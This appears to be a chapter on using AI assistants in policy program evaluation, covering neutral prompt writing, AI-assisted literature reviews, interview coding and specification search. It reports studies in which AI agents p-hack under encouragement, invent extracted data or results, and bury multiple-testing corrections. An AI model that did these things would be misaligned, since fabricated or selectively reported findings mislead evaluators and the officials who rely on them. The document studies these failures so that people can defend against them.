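Suppose an evaluator has the data from the smaller training study. A hurried prompt might look like this:

> You are a policy adviser to the Secretary of the employment department. I've attached the outcome data, the course brochure and the minister's launch speech. The department hopes to show before the spending review that the course got people into work. Analyze the data and summarize how the course raised employment, leaving out people who never really took part. Then recommend how to expand it. Be honest and don't just tell me what I want to hear.

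A neutral version could be:

> The attached file covers 1,000 people who started a job-training course and 1,000 similar people who did not. The employment figures come from tax records. One year after the course, was the share of people with jobs higher, lower or about the same among those who started it? Give the difference in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval. Keep everyone in their original group, including people who left the course early. Then explain what the results support, what remains uncertain and what this study cannot show. If you think a different analysis would be better, explain why and report both results.

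The prompt no longer gives the AI the role of an adviser, because an adviser's point of view doesn't help it find out what the data show. When the evaluator later needs a summary for the Secretary, a separate prompt can describe the reader.

The revised instructions also leave out the department's hopes and the spending review, since neither should affect the analysis. They add the source of the employment figures, which is relevant because the assistant can tell from the source that informal jobs are missing.

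The original instruction, "Summarize how the course raised employment," assumed that the course had raised employment. The revised version asks a question with three possible answers, and its request for a confidence interval makes the uncertainty harder to leave out of the answer.

The new version reverses the instruction to leave out people who "never really took part," because dropping early leavers inflates the estimate even when the prompt's tone is neutral. The phrase was also vague enough for the assistant to choose its own cutoff. An evaluator should decide whom to count before seeing the results and write that decision into the prompt.

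The brochure and the speech are no longer attached because they contain no outcome data. An evaluator still worried about hints could also relabel the groups A and B so that the assistant can't tell which one took the course. This would help only if the rest of the prompt contained no hints. In the finance experiment, hiding the companies' names hardly changed the effect of an assigned role.

The request to recommend an expansion belongs in a later conversation, if anywhere. It implied to the assistant that the conclusion had already been decided, and a finding of no clear effect would have contradicted the next instruction. A better question to ask then is whether the findings support expanding, changing, continuing or closing the course.

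The revised prompt replaces "Be honest and don't just tell me what I want to hear" with a request to state what the results support, what they leave uncertain and what they can't show. The old line also signaled that the user wanted a particular answer, and the rest of the original prompt had made clear which one.

The last sentence of the new prompt lets the assistant disagree with the evaluator's method. Without it, a tightly written prompt could stop a capable model from pointing out a real mistake. But the assistant has to report both results, so the evaluator can see how much the change matters. This also means the evaluator can't keep only the more welcome result without leaving a trace in the record.

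## Reviewing earlier studies with AI

Evaluators usually judge a program partly against earlier research on similar ones. That research suggests how large an effect to expect, and for a new program it may be the only evidence. A *systematic review* gathers the research using a method others can repeat. The reviewers choose a question, search for studies, screen out the irrelevant ones, extract data from the rest, combine the results and summarize them. An AI assistant can help with each step. It can also summarize the research on, say, job training in a minute, but then nobody can see how it handled those steps.

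Whether a client wants earlier programs to look effective depends on how it will use the review. A department asking for money to start a course will want strong earlier results. If its own course later has a modest effect, the department will be happier to see weak earlier results, because they make the course look better by comparison. Anyone checking a review for bias therefore needs to know what the client will use it for.

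### The question and the search

A client can get a favorable review by narrowing its question. If job training raises earnings for only a few months, a review of earnings "in the first six months" will favor the program even if the evaluator does it carefully. An AI assistant might suggest this limit itself if the evaluator asks for help refining the question and mentions that the department hopes to expand the training. A reader can spot the problem by comparing the question with the program's stated aims. Six months is too short, for example, if the department promised lasting jobs.

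Search terms can also imply a preferred answer. Batzner and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval systems favored information that matched the perspective in the query. A search for "benefits of job training" may miss studies that "effects of job training" would find. The evaluator can check by also searching for "job training no effect" and seeing whether relevant new studies appear.

AI can also skew a literature search in ways unrelated to what the user wants, such as by favoring heavily cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references supplied by ten models. Among the real references, the median had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. A local evaluation that found no effect is rarely cited that often, so a review that relies on a model's own suggestions could easily miss it.

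AI search doesn't have to narrow what people read, though. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 246 million views and downloads of papers to track what people read after Microsoft launched its AI search tool, Bing Chat, in February 2023. Users of AI search moved toward newer and less-cited work. They still chose what to open, which may explain the difference.

### Screening, and how four missing studies change the answer

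At the screening stage, reviewers read titles and abstracts and drop the studies that don't meet their inclusion criteria. Suppose 12 studies of job training are relevant, and for simplicity all count equally. Four find that training raised earnings by 0.20 standard deviations, and eight find 0.02. The mean effect is:

(4 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.02) / 12 = 0.08

If the review leaves out four of the weak studies, the mean becomes:

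(4 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.02) / 8 = 0.11

The effect has grown by more than a third, although every number in the review is correct.

A client could bring this about with a sensible-sounding rule, such as excluding courses shorter than a month because its own course lasts six months. The rule might be right, but it has to apply to the strong studies as well. If two of the strong studies also covered short courses, dropping them too leaves two strong and four weak studies, and the mean returns to 0.08.

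An assistant can apply a vague rule unevenly. If told to exclude studies "not comparable with our program", it has to decide what is comparable, and after reading a glowing description of the program it may judge studies of failed programs less comparable than studies of successful ones. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) found that recurring causes of disagreement between AI and human screeners included unclear boundaries in key terms, too much weight on keywords and wrong guesses about a study's topic. These are general errors, but a client's wishes would be most able to influence the decision where terms are unclear.

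General errors alone can produce the same result as a slanted rule. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an AI system that screened titles and abstracts on seven pathogens kept 72% of the relevant studies. At that rate it would lose three or four of the 12 training studies. If it lost four at random, the chance that all four were weak ones would be about one in seven (70 of the 495 possible sets of four). A mean of 0.11 therefore does not prove that anyone slanted the review, and the reasons for excluding each study are much better evidence.

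Other systems did better in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, which covers five reviews, including one of economic evaluations. When screening titles and abstracts, two of the three models kept at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review, and the third kept 77% to 89%. According to a joint statement by four review organizations (Flemyng et al., 2025), a lone human screener has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. The organizations suggest that AI could serve as a second reviewer.

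Some researchers combine several models. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept a decision only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all agree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends a trial run on 50 to 100 studies, human review of every disagreement and spot checks of the unanimous decisions. These checks should catch one model's random mistakes, but they protect less well against a client's preference, because three models given the same slanted rule may well agree on the wrong answer.

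### Extracting the numbers

Extraction means copying each study's results and main features into a common table. AI tools vary widely in how accurately they do this. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* describes a health economics review in which AI-assisted extraction was right 73% of the time on average and made at least one error for every study. About a quarter of the cost figures were wrong, which would be a serious problem in a value for money evaluation. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues report scores of about 89% to 92% for ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit, but seven items, or 4% of the extracted data, were made up.

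In the training example, copying a single 0.02 as 0.20 would raise the mean from 0.08 to 0.095, and the opposite mistake would lower it to 0.065. Errors like these make a review less reliable, but they bias it only if more of them go one way than the other.

A client's preference is more likely to affect which correct number an AI assistant picks than to make it report a wrong one. One study may report earnings after six months and after two years, both for everyone who enrolled and for those who finished. An assistant told to extract "the main effect" has to choose among these four results, and a prompt written in hopeful terms could influence its choice. A reviewer who checked the number against the paper would find it there and wouldn't see the bias. The extraction form therefore needs to specify the outcome, the follow-up period and the group, so that a reviewer can check whether the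 assistant took the right number.

### Spin in the studies themselves

The studies may already contain spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects AI models, using 30 abstracts of cancer trials. None of the treatments had shown a significant benefit on a main outcome, but the abstracts made them sound effective. For an earlier study, other researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin. Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 models and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

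On average, the models rated the version with spin 3.38 points higher, while the human experts in the earlier study had rated it only 0.71 points higher. For example, one abstract emphasized that an extra test had found more disease among women with mildly abnormal results, while its neutral version reported no significant difference overall. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit 7 with the spin and 3 without it.

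The slant came from the trials' authors. It isn't sycophancy, because the user expressed no wish. But in program evaluation, where Vaganay also found signs of spin, a study's authors may have worked for the same department that is now paying for the review. An assistant can therefore carry a client's influence from an old report into a new one, even if it has no information about the client.

Models could often recognize the spin but were still swayed by it. On average, they correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, but even those that were right more than 80% of the time reacted to it more strongly than the experts did. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the difference from 3.38 to 1.14. The same approach helped less with a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, though the neutral versions of those were written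 by GPT-4o and may have been less reliable.

The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do better. An evaluator doesn't have to rely on that improvement, because a paper's results section usually contains the numbers that are understated in the abstract. Giving the assistant the full paper may not be enough if it can also search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that, given the same search results, models varied widely in how often they answered without opening any pages, from 2.6% to 76.0% of questions. They misrepresented a source in 6.4% of cases when they used only search snippets and in 2.3% when they had opened the page they cited. For a research paper, the snippet often comes from the abstract.

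### Combining and summarizing the results

Reviewers average the results of similar studies, usually giving more weight to more precise ones. When the studies differ too much to average, reviewers describe the pattern in words, which leaves more room for a preference to influence the summary. All 12 training studies had estimates above zero, so an assistant could truthfully write that "all 12 studies found positive effects", even though eight of them found almost no effect. A reader would notice this only if the review listed the 12 estimates.

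Summaries also tend to claim more than the studies did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped limits on who the result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "The course raised earnings among 400 laid-off factory workers" could become "Job training raises earnings."

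Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries by experts and found that the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly in breadth from the original abstracts.

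Some of these changes are harmless, since "worked" and "works" often mean much the same to a reader. Overgeneralizing does not always help the client either, since it would also turn "This course did not raise earnings" into "Job training does not raise earnings." It favors programs mainly when the studies the assistant has read are favorable, which makes the earlier search and screening matter more.

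AI models also seem to write less critically about earlier research. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences that cited other work from 1,746 computational linguistics papers and had six models write replacements. About 19% of the original sentences disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the citing paper's own, compared with 11% to 17% of the replacements. Where the original was critical, the replacement was supportive in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%. The models saw the surrounding sentences but not the cited papers, so this is evidence about their usual tone rather than how they read a study. An evaluator who asks a model for a literature section could still get one in which two conflicting studies appear to agree.

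### When the user states a preference

Nearly all of these experiments measure errors that occur regardless of what the user wants. A direct test of client pressure would have a model review the same studies for a hopeful user, a skeptical one and a neutral one, and would then compare which studies the model excluded and what it concluded in each case.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the last steps of a review. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, trial abstracts from published medical reviews and asked about the same abstracts in opposite ways, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer said that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect. Two answers to the same positively worded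 question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to oppositely worded questions.

The wording therefore changed about four conclusions in 100, while random variation changed nearly 24 in 100 even when the question was identical. Wording had a bigger effect in longer conversations, where the user also mentioned friends' experiences and announced a decision. In those conversations, conclusions agreed 78.4% of the time with the same wording and 70.7% with the opposite wording. An evaluator who discusses a review with an assistant at length may be more likely to get an answer influenced by wording than one who asks a single question.

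The test provides only limited evidence of sycophancy. Yun and colleagues measured whether the conclusions changed, but not whether they moved toward what the user seemed to want. The users were imaginary patients, and the researchers had already chosen the abstracts, so the test did not cover search or screening.

A model may also change its tone without changing its conclusion. Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of results from a study large enough to rule out a meaningful effect, and told it to look hard for positive signals. All 30 responses still drew the right conclusion, but 27 were no longer neutral in tone. The test used a single set of results, not a review, and the instruction was far blunter than most evaluators would write.

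Including the studies in the prompt may offer some protection against sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when the user disagreed with an apparently reliable source, models sided with the source more often than with the user. But they also gave a claim more weight when the prompt described its source as more reliable, so an assistant may give too much weight to a department's publicity if someone labels it "independent evaluation".

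Current evidence suggests that an AI-assisted review is more likely to go wrong by missing studies, repeating spin from the studies it finds or overgeneralizing their results than by deferring to the user. The evidence points this way partly because researchers have tested for the first three errors much more than for deference. Even without deference, some of these errors favor a client who wants good news about earlier programs.

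### The joint position and RAISE

Four organizations that set standards for systematic reviews agreed in 2025 that reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor or integrity of the review (Flemyng et al.). Under their common position, people must oversee the AI, and the reviewers remain responsible for the result. The four are Cochrane and JBI, which work on health care; the Campbell Collaboration, which works on social policy; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

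Reviewers should disclose any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including AI that decides whether a study is eligible, extracts data or drafts text about the strength of the evidence. They generally don't need to disclose AI that only corrects spelling or grammar. Their report should give the tool's name, version and date of use, explain what it did and why it was suitable, and discuss its limitations. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the outputs. They should plan all this in the protocol, before the review starts.

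The position is based on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers by more than 30 authors. The first paper has recommendations for everyone from reviewers to software developers, the second covers building and testing tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, an April 2026 slide deck by Thomas and Hair, describes three possible decisions about a tool. Reviewers can proceed if strong evidence supports the proposed use, proceed with extra checks if the evidence has gaps, or not use the tool.

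Thomas and Hair also distinguish validation from verification. For screening and extraction, reviewers should validate the tool by testing whether it performs well enough on their particular review, though there is no agreed standard for "well enough". For drafting text or translating search terms, it is enough for a person to verify the output. One slide reads "Summarisation is not synthesis", a useful warning for anyone who plans to upload 12 papers and ask an AI tool what they show.

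These rules would catch many general errors, but a tool can pass validation and still produce results that favor the client. If the reviewers test it with a neutral prompt and later use it in a conversation that repeatedly mentions what the department hopes to find, the test no longer applies. The trial run should use the same prompt, attachments and memory settings as the real review.

Better evidence on the general performance of AI tools may come soon. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a study comparing these tools with traditional methods in roughly 15 Cochrane review updates. Cochrane aimed to have results in late 2026.

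### Safeguards for an ordinary evaluation

Few evaluations have the resources for a full Cochrane review, but even a small one can have a written protocol that sets out the question, search terms, outcome and inclusion criteria. The evaluator posts it on a public register before the search so that later changes are visible. This works less well if the evaluator already knows the literature and can guess which criteria will exclude studies with unwelcome findings. An independent reviewer who also knows the field could check the criteria before the evaluator posts them.

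The criteria should be precise enough for a person and an assistant to apply them in the same way:

> Include studies that compare people who took a job-training course of at least four weeks with similar people who did not, and that report earnings one to two years after the course. Ignore whether the results were favorable. When in doubt, include the study and explain why.

If the evaluator finds a good reason to change a criterion, the assistant should screen all the studies again, including those already accepted. The review can then report the mean under both versions of the criterion. A reader who sees 0.08 and 0.11 side by side can ask what the four missing studies were.

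Each exclusion needs a recorded reason. Some software already records these, such as the *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which stores the model's reasons for each decision along with the model name, prompt version, criteria and time. A random check of the log can easily miss a few wrongly rejected studies, just as it can miss invented references, so it is better to concentrate on studies that were nearly included, such as those that met every criterion but one.

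Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and that a second person compare the results and settle the differences. A small team could do this for a random sample of the data, plus the main result of every study. The second person ideally shouldn't know what the client hopes to hear.

The differences can also help separate ordinary errors from bias. Suppose the comparison finds ten mistakes by the assistant, and nine make earlier programs look better. If mistakes were independent and equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favor the programs only about 1% of the time. The evaluator should then check the prompt for hints that favorable findings are wanted and repeat the whole extraction, because correcting the ten known mistakes would not fix any similar ones outside the sample.

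## Analyzing interviews and outcome data

After reviewing earlier studies, the evaluator turns to the program's own data. In the training study, these might be interviews with 60 trainees and a year of employment records for all 2,000 people. An AI assistant can help analyze both. Both analyses require judgment calls, such as what counts as praise for the course or which trainees belong in the sample, and a client's wishes can influence them.

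### How an AI model codes interviews

Researchers *code* interviews by attaching labels such as "helped find work" or "poor teaching" to passages. A codebook defines each label. Once every transcript is coded, the evaluator can count how many people raised a subject and compare groups.

To have a model code the transcripts, the evaluator writes a prompt with a label's definition, rules for borderline cases and a few worked examples, followed by one passage. The model outputs a yes or no for the label, often after a sentence of explanation. A short program repeats this for each label on every passage and collects the answers in a table.

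A label's definition can change the finding. Suppose a trainee says, "I started at the warehouse in March, a month after the course. My cousin works there." This passage gets the label "helped find work" if the label covers anyone who found a job after the course, but not if the trainee has to credit the course. The loose definition might fit 33 of the 60 trainees and the strict one 18, so the report could say that the course helped 55% of them find work, or 30%. If the assistant writes the codebook, the evaluator may not notice that there was a choice. Asking a model to "find the main themes" is riskier still, because it leaves no written definition to check.

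### When coding errors depend on who is speaking

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) gave an early warning about using AI to code interviews in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*. They had 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them. They gave the same task to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The prompts were careful. For example, the label for religious aspirations applied to a parent who hoped a child would become a religious scholar, but not to one who only mentioned that the child already attended a religious school.

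The models made many errors, but it matters more that the errors depended on who was speaking. Suppose 40% of younger trainees and 40% of older ones complain about the course. If a model misses a quarter of the complaints in each group, both figures fall to 30% and the comparison between the groups is still right. If it misses a quarter of the younger trainees' complaints but half of the older ones', perhaps because older people complain more indirectly, the figures become 30% and 20%. The evaluator would then wrongly report that older trainees were happier with the course.

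Ashwin and colleagues got better results from small models that they trained on the sociologists' own labels. They argued that an evaluator needs some human coding anyway to check a large model for bias, and might as well use that coding for training. All three large models are now obsolete, and they worked from machine translations of interviews about a community that their training data probably barely covered. A current model might do far better on English interviews about job training, but the evaluator would still need human coding to check.

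### Changing the result by changing the model or prompt

Two years later, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues examined in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) how AI labels affect the statistics calculated from them. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science, with texts such as tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos. Eighteen models labeled the texts, each with at least five versions of the prompt, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of AI labels.

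The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong if the AI labels showed a significant difference that was absent from the human labels, missed one that was present, or reversed its direction. The largest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Most of the errors were missed differences, so careless AI coding is more likely to miss a real difference than to produce a false one. Evaluators could therefore miss that the course failed older trainees.

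Someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination made it disappear in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. An evaluator could run several combinations, report only the one whose result the client would like best, and still describe that one accurately in the methods section.

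These percentages exaggerate the danger in one respect. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were at least 90 chances to get the wrong answer, and some models were tiny ones that few evaluators would choose. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4o or earlier. *Language Model Hacking*, a reply to the study, points out that researchers who analyze text with software have long had this kind of freedom. It argues that language models mainly make such analysis easy for almost anyone and add a vast number of choices, many of which go unreported.

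Better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, compared with 21% for the type of task and 8% for the model's accuracy. No style of prompt was reliably safer, but rewording a prompt can still reverse a result, because a small change in the labels can change the outcome of a close comparison. When the result was near the threshold for significance, the error rate approached 70%.

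Neither study told the models which result was wanted, so neither measured sycophancy. They do show that AI coding gives an evaluator who hopes for a particular finding many results to choose from. An evaluator can easily test whether revealing the client's hopes changes a model's labels, and by how much, by having it code the same 50 passages with and without that information in the prompt.

### Specification search

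An analyst has to choose a specification for employment records, even though they seem to leave less room for interpretation than interviews do. In the training study, the outcome could be any job, a full-time job or earnings. The analyst could measure it after six or twelve months; include everyone, only those who finished the training or only those under 30; and adjust for nothing, for age and sex, or for a longer list of characteristics. These choices give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 specifications, most of which an expert could defend.

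*Specification search*, also called p-hacking, means trying many specifications and reporting the one with the most welcome result. The "p" is the *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the program had no effect. Analysts usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which normally means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the course does nothing, each specification still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit. With 54 independent specifications, the chance that at least one does so is:

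1 − 0.975⁵⁴ ≈ 75%

The real figure would be lower, because specifications that use data on the same people tend to give similar results. Even so, the client has a good chance of finding a result it likes.

Honest analysts disagree for the same reason. In one experiment, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

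AI agents can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code answered six questions about trading in an American stock market fund. Asked whether daily trading volume had changed, the 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 5% a year. On another question, which defined its measure exactly, all 150 found a decline, with similar estimates. An evaluation question such as "Did employment rise?" leaves as much open to interpretation as the question about volume.

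The first round of this experiment cost a median of $3.17 and took 53 minutes per agent. A similar study with 164 human teams took an estimated 27 person-years. Time used to limit how many specifications an evaluator under pressure could try, since running 54 by hand could take days. An agent may finish the search in an hour, and may do it within a single request, so the evaluator sees only the final result.

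### Do coding agents search when the user wants a result?

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, using data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each analyzed every dataset ten times under each of eight prompts, for 640 runs in total. The estimates stayed stable under ordinary pressure, and the agents refused when the prompt directly asked for a significant result.

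Another instruction did lead the agents to search through specifications, and the estimates then moved more in studies with flexible designs than in a randomized trial. This makes sense because random assignment makes the groups similar from the start, so adjusting for age or earlier earnings changes little. Without random assignment, the estimate can depend heavily on the adjustments. Many program evaluations use a comparison group that wasn't randomly assigned, and a search can distort these evaluations most.

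The steady estimates should reassure evaluators who worry that mentioning the client's hopes will ruin an analysis. In the hospital experiment by Allen and Peterson, however, a prompt beginning "I want to show" changed the estimates. The tasks and models differed, so neither result is enough to predict how an agent would respond in a particular evaluation.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* helps to explain the difference. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave agents the soccer data, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and an American election survey. They gave each agent a hypothesis, specified exactly which quantity to estimate, and asked whether the data supported the hypothesis. Depending on the version, the prompt described the hypothesis as implausible or plausible, was neutral, or included an instruction to look for support. The strongest version openly encouraged p-hacking. Four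 models produced 4,946 runs.

The share of runs that concluded "supported" was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. Calling it plausible instead made only a modest difference. The agents therefore responded far more to an instruction to search than to an opinion about the answer. An evaluator who writes "the department expects good results" is closer to calling the hypothesis plausible, while one who keeps replying "try another approach" until the result improves is closer to giving the strongest encouragement.

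Bertran and colleagues also had another AI model audit each run, using the full record of the agent's work. It rejected 57% of the runs from the most encouraging prompts and 21% of those from skeptical prompts. Leaving out the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it, because some of the slanted analyses were technically sound. An audit is well suited to catching problems that appeared in some pilot runs, where agents reported invented results or repeated the published findings from memory instead of analyzing the data.

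### Newer agents resist opinions but still look for findings

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao and colleagues gave agents strong views for or against immigration, then had them analyze whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned views. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (November 2026), Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the test. Their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents, 13 found a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. No agent using the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

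They then tried a more realistic request, in which a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent reported that countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed, which the think tank presumably didn't want to hear. It led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 further runs, and in 11 of 20 when the request came from the anti-immigration side.

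This is some of the best evidence that a current agent can ignore its user's political preference. But the agent still favored a clear result. It had tried six outcomes and picked this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate".

That preference had serious consequences in another of their tests, which closely resembles a program evaluation. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomized trials of an employment support program with 2,000 participants at four sites. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and health, after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and encouraged it to explore the data.

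GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result for 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 54%. An agent that tried only the 18 combinations of outcome and date would have found a significant result in at most about 60% of datasets if the outcomes were independent, so the first three agents must often have tried other variations too, such as different samples or adjustments.

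Random assignment didn't prevent this. It protects the comparison for an outcome chosen in advance, but it doesn't stop someone from choosing the outcome after seeing the results.

The request invited exploration, and the prompt told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A question such as "Did the program raise employment after 12 months?" would have left them far less to choose. The agents weren't asked for good news, and by chance alone, about half of the false findings would show harm. Client pressure would matter after an agent reported its finding, because an evaluator with a hopeful client has less reason to question a significant benefit than a significant harm, and can ask for another finding if the first shows harm.

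Most of the agents took into account that running many tests can produce misleading results. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models adjusted nearly all of their significant results for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the headline finding, and they put it at the start of the written report in at most a quarter of cases. An evaluator who copied only the opening paragraph would therefore usually omit the adjustment.

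Reviewing the chosen analysis doesn't reveal the search either. In another test, GPT-6-Luna analyzed data from a famous study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. Other AI models judged over 98% of its analyses to be methodologically sound. Yet GPT-6-Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result.

### Measuring how much the agent searched

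An evaluator can't replay a human analyst's week of work on different data, but can rerun an agent from the same starting point. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value. They draw many smaller samples from the data and sort them by whether the agent's chosen analysis looks at least as significant on them as it did originally. They then run a fresh agent on each sample, with the same prompt, and record how often it chooses that analysis again. The correction is:

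corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *a* is the share of favorable samples on which the agent repeats its choice, and *b* is the same share among the other samples. If the results didn't influence the choice, *a* equals *b* and the p-value stays the same. In the minimum wage test, the original p-value was 0.025, *a* was 12.6% and *b* was 7.2%. The corrected p-value is about 0.043, so the evidence was weaker than it first looked.

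In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna had reported a significant effect 98% of the time. The correction reduced false findings to about 5%, the intended rate. The method needs hundreds of extra runs per analysis, which will be more than many small evaluations can manage. It also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, so it can't correct for an evaluator who kept revising the prompt until the result would please the client.

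### Fixing the codebook and checking it by hand

The cheapest protection for interviews is to finish the codebook before coding begins. For the training study, one entry could read:

> Apply "helped find work" only if the trainee credits the course with a job or a job interview. Do not apply it just because the trainee found a job after the course. Apply "did not help find work" if the trainee says the course made no difference. If neither fits, answer "unclear".

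The second label matters because an evaluator whose codebook lists mostly benefits will find mostly benefits. The evaluator also needs to use the same model, version and prompt for every transcript. Coding a few trial transcripts will usually expose bad definitions, which the evaluator can reasonably revise. After that, any change means recoding every transcript, just as changing a review's inclusion criteria means screening every study again.

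Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter version. The researcher publicly registers the labeling procedure, then runs it on the next model to be released. Because that model doesn't exist yet at registration, the researcher can't adjust the prompt to get a welcome result from it. But nobody knows in advance how well the new model will label the data, and an evaluation with a deadline may not be able to wait for it.

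People should also code a random sample of passages without seeing the AI's labels, and ideally without knowing what the client hopes for. Two coders are better than one because their disagreements show which definitions are unclear. For a small set of interviews, it may be simplest for people to code everything, as Itad ended up doing with its 50 or so Nigerian interviews.

The human sample has to be large enough to compare groups. If the AI agrees with the human coders on about 90% of passages, and the sample has 50 passages from older trainees and 50 from younger ones, a gap in accuracy of up to about 12 percentage points could be chance. A sample that size would reveal a model that badly misreads older trainees, but not one that is only slightly less accurate on them. The passages should also be unpublished. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) warn in *Large Language Models* that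 forecasts from text aren't valid if the model's training data overlap with the sample. Similarly, a model could look more accurate than it is on transcripts whose published labels it has already seen.

Human labels can also replace the AI's labels altogether. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and AI labels without correction. But a sample of 100 passages will miss many real differences. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the AI ones also reduced false positives, but in some cases raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The small human sample is the safer choice if the main worry is that a report will claim too much.

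### Registering the main specification and reporting every run

For outcome data, the evaluator can put the main specification on a public register before anyone sees the results:

> The main outcome is any paid work in the tax records 12 months after the course began. The analysis includes all 2,000 people in their original groups. The result is the difference between the groups in percentage points, adjusted for age, sex and employment in the previous year, with a 95% confidence interval. People missing from the tax records count as not in paid work.

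The agent runs the registered analysis first, and the report leads with it. Registration also makes a real effect easier to detect. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the simulated program a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a test chosen in advance found it 79% of the time. A test that let the agent choose the analysis and then corrected for its search found an effect only about 50% of the time.

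A registered specification can still favor the client if program staff have already seen monitoring data and suggest, even in good faith, the follow-up date with the stronger effect. The evaluator should ask who has seen which data and record the answer. The evaluator may also find something unexpected in the data, such as a tax office changing its definition of work halfway through. As in a review, the evaluator can then depart from the plan but should report the results of both the planned and the revised analyses.

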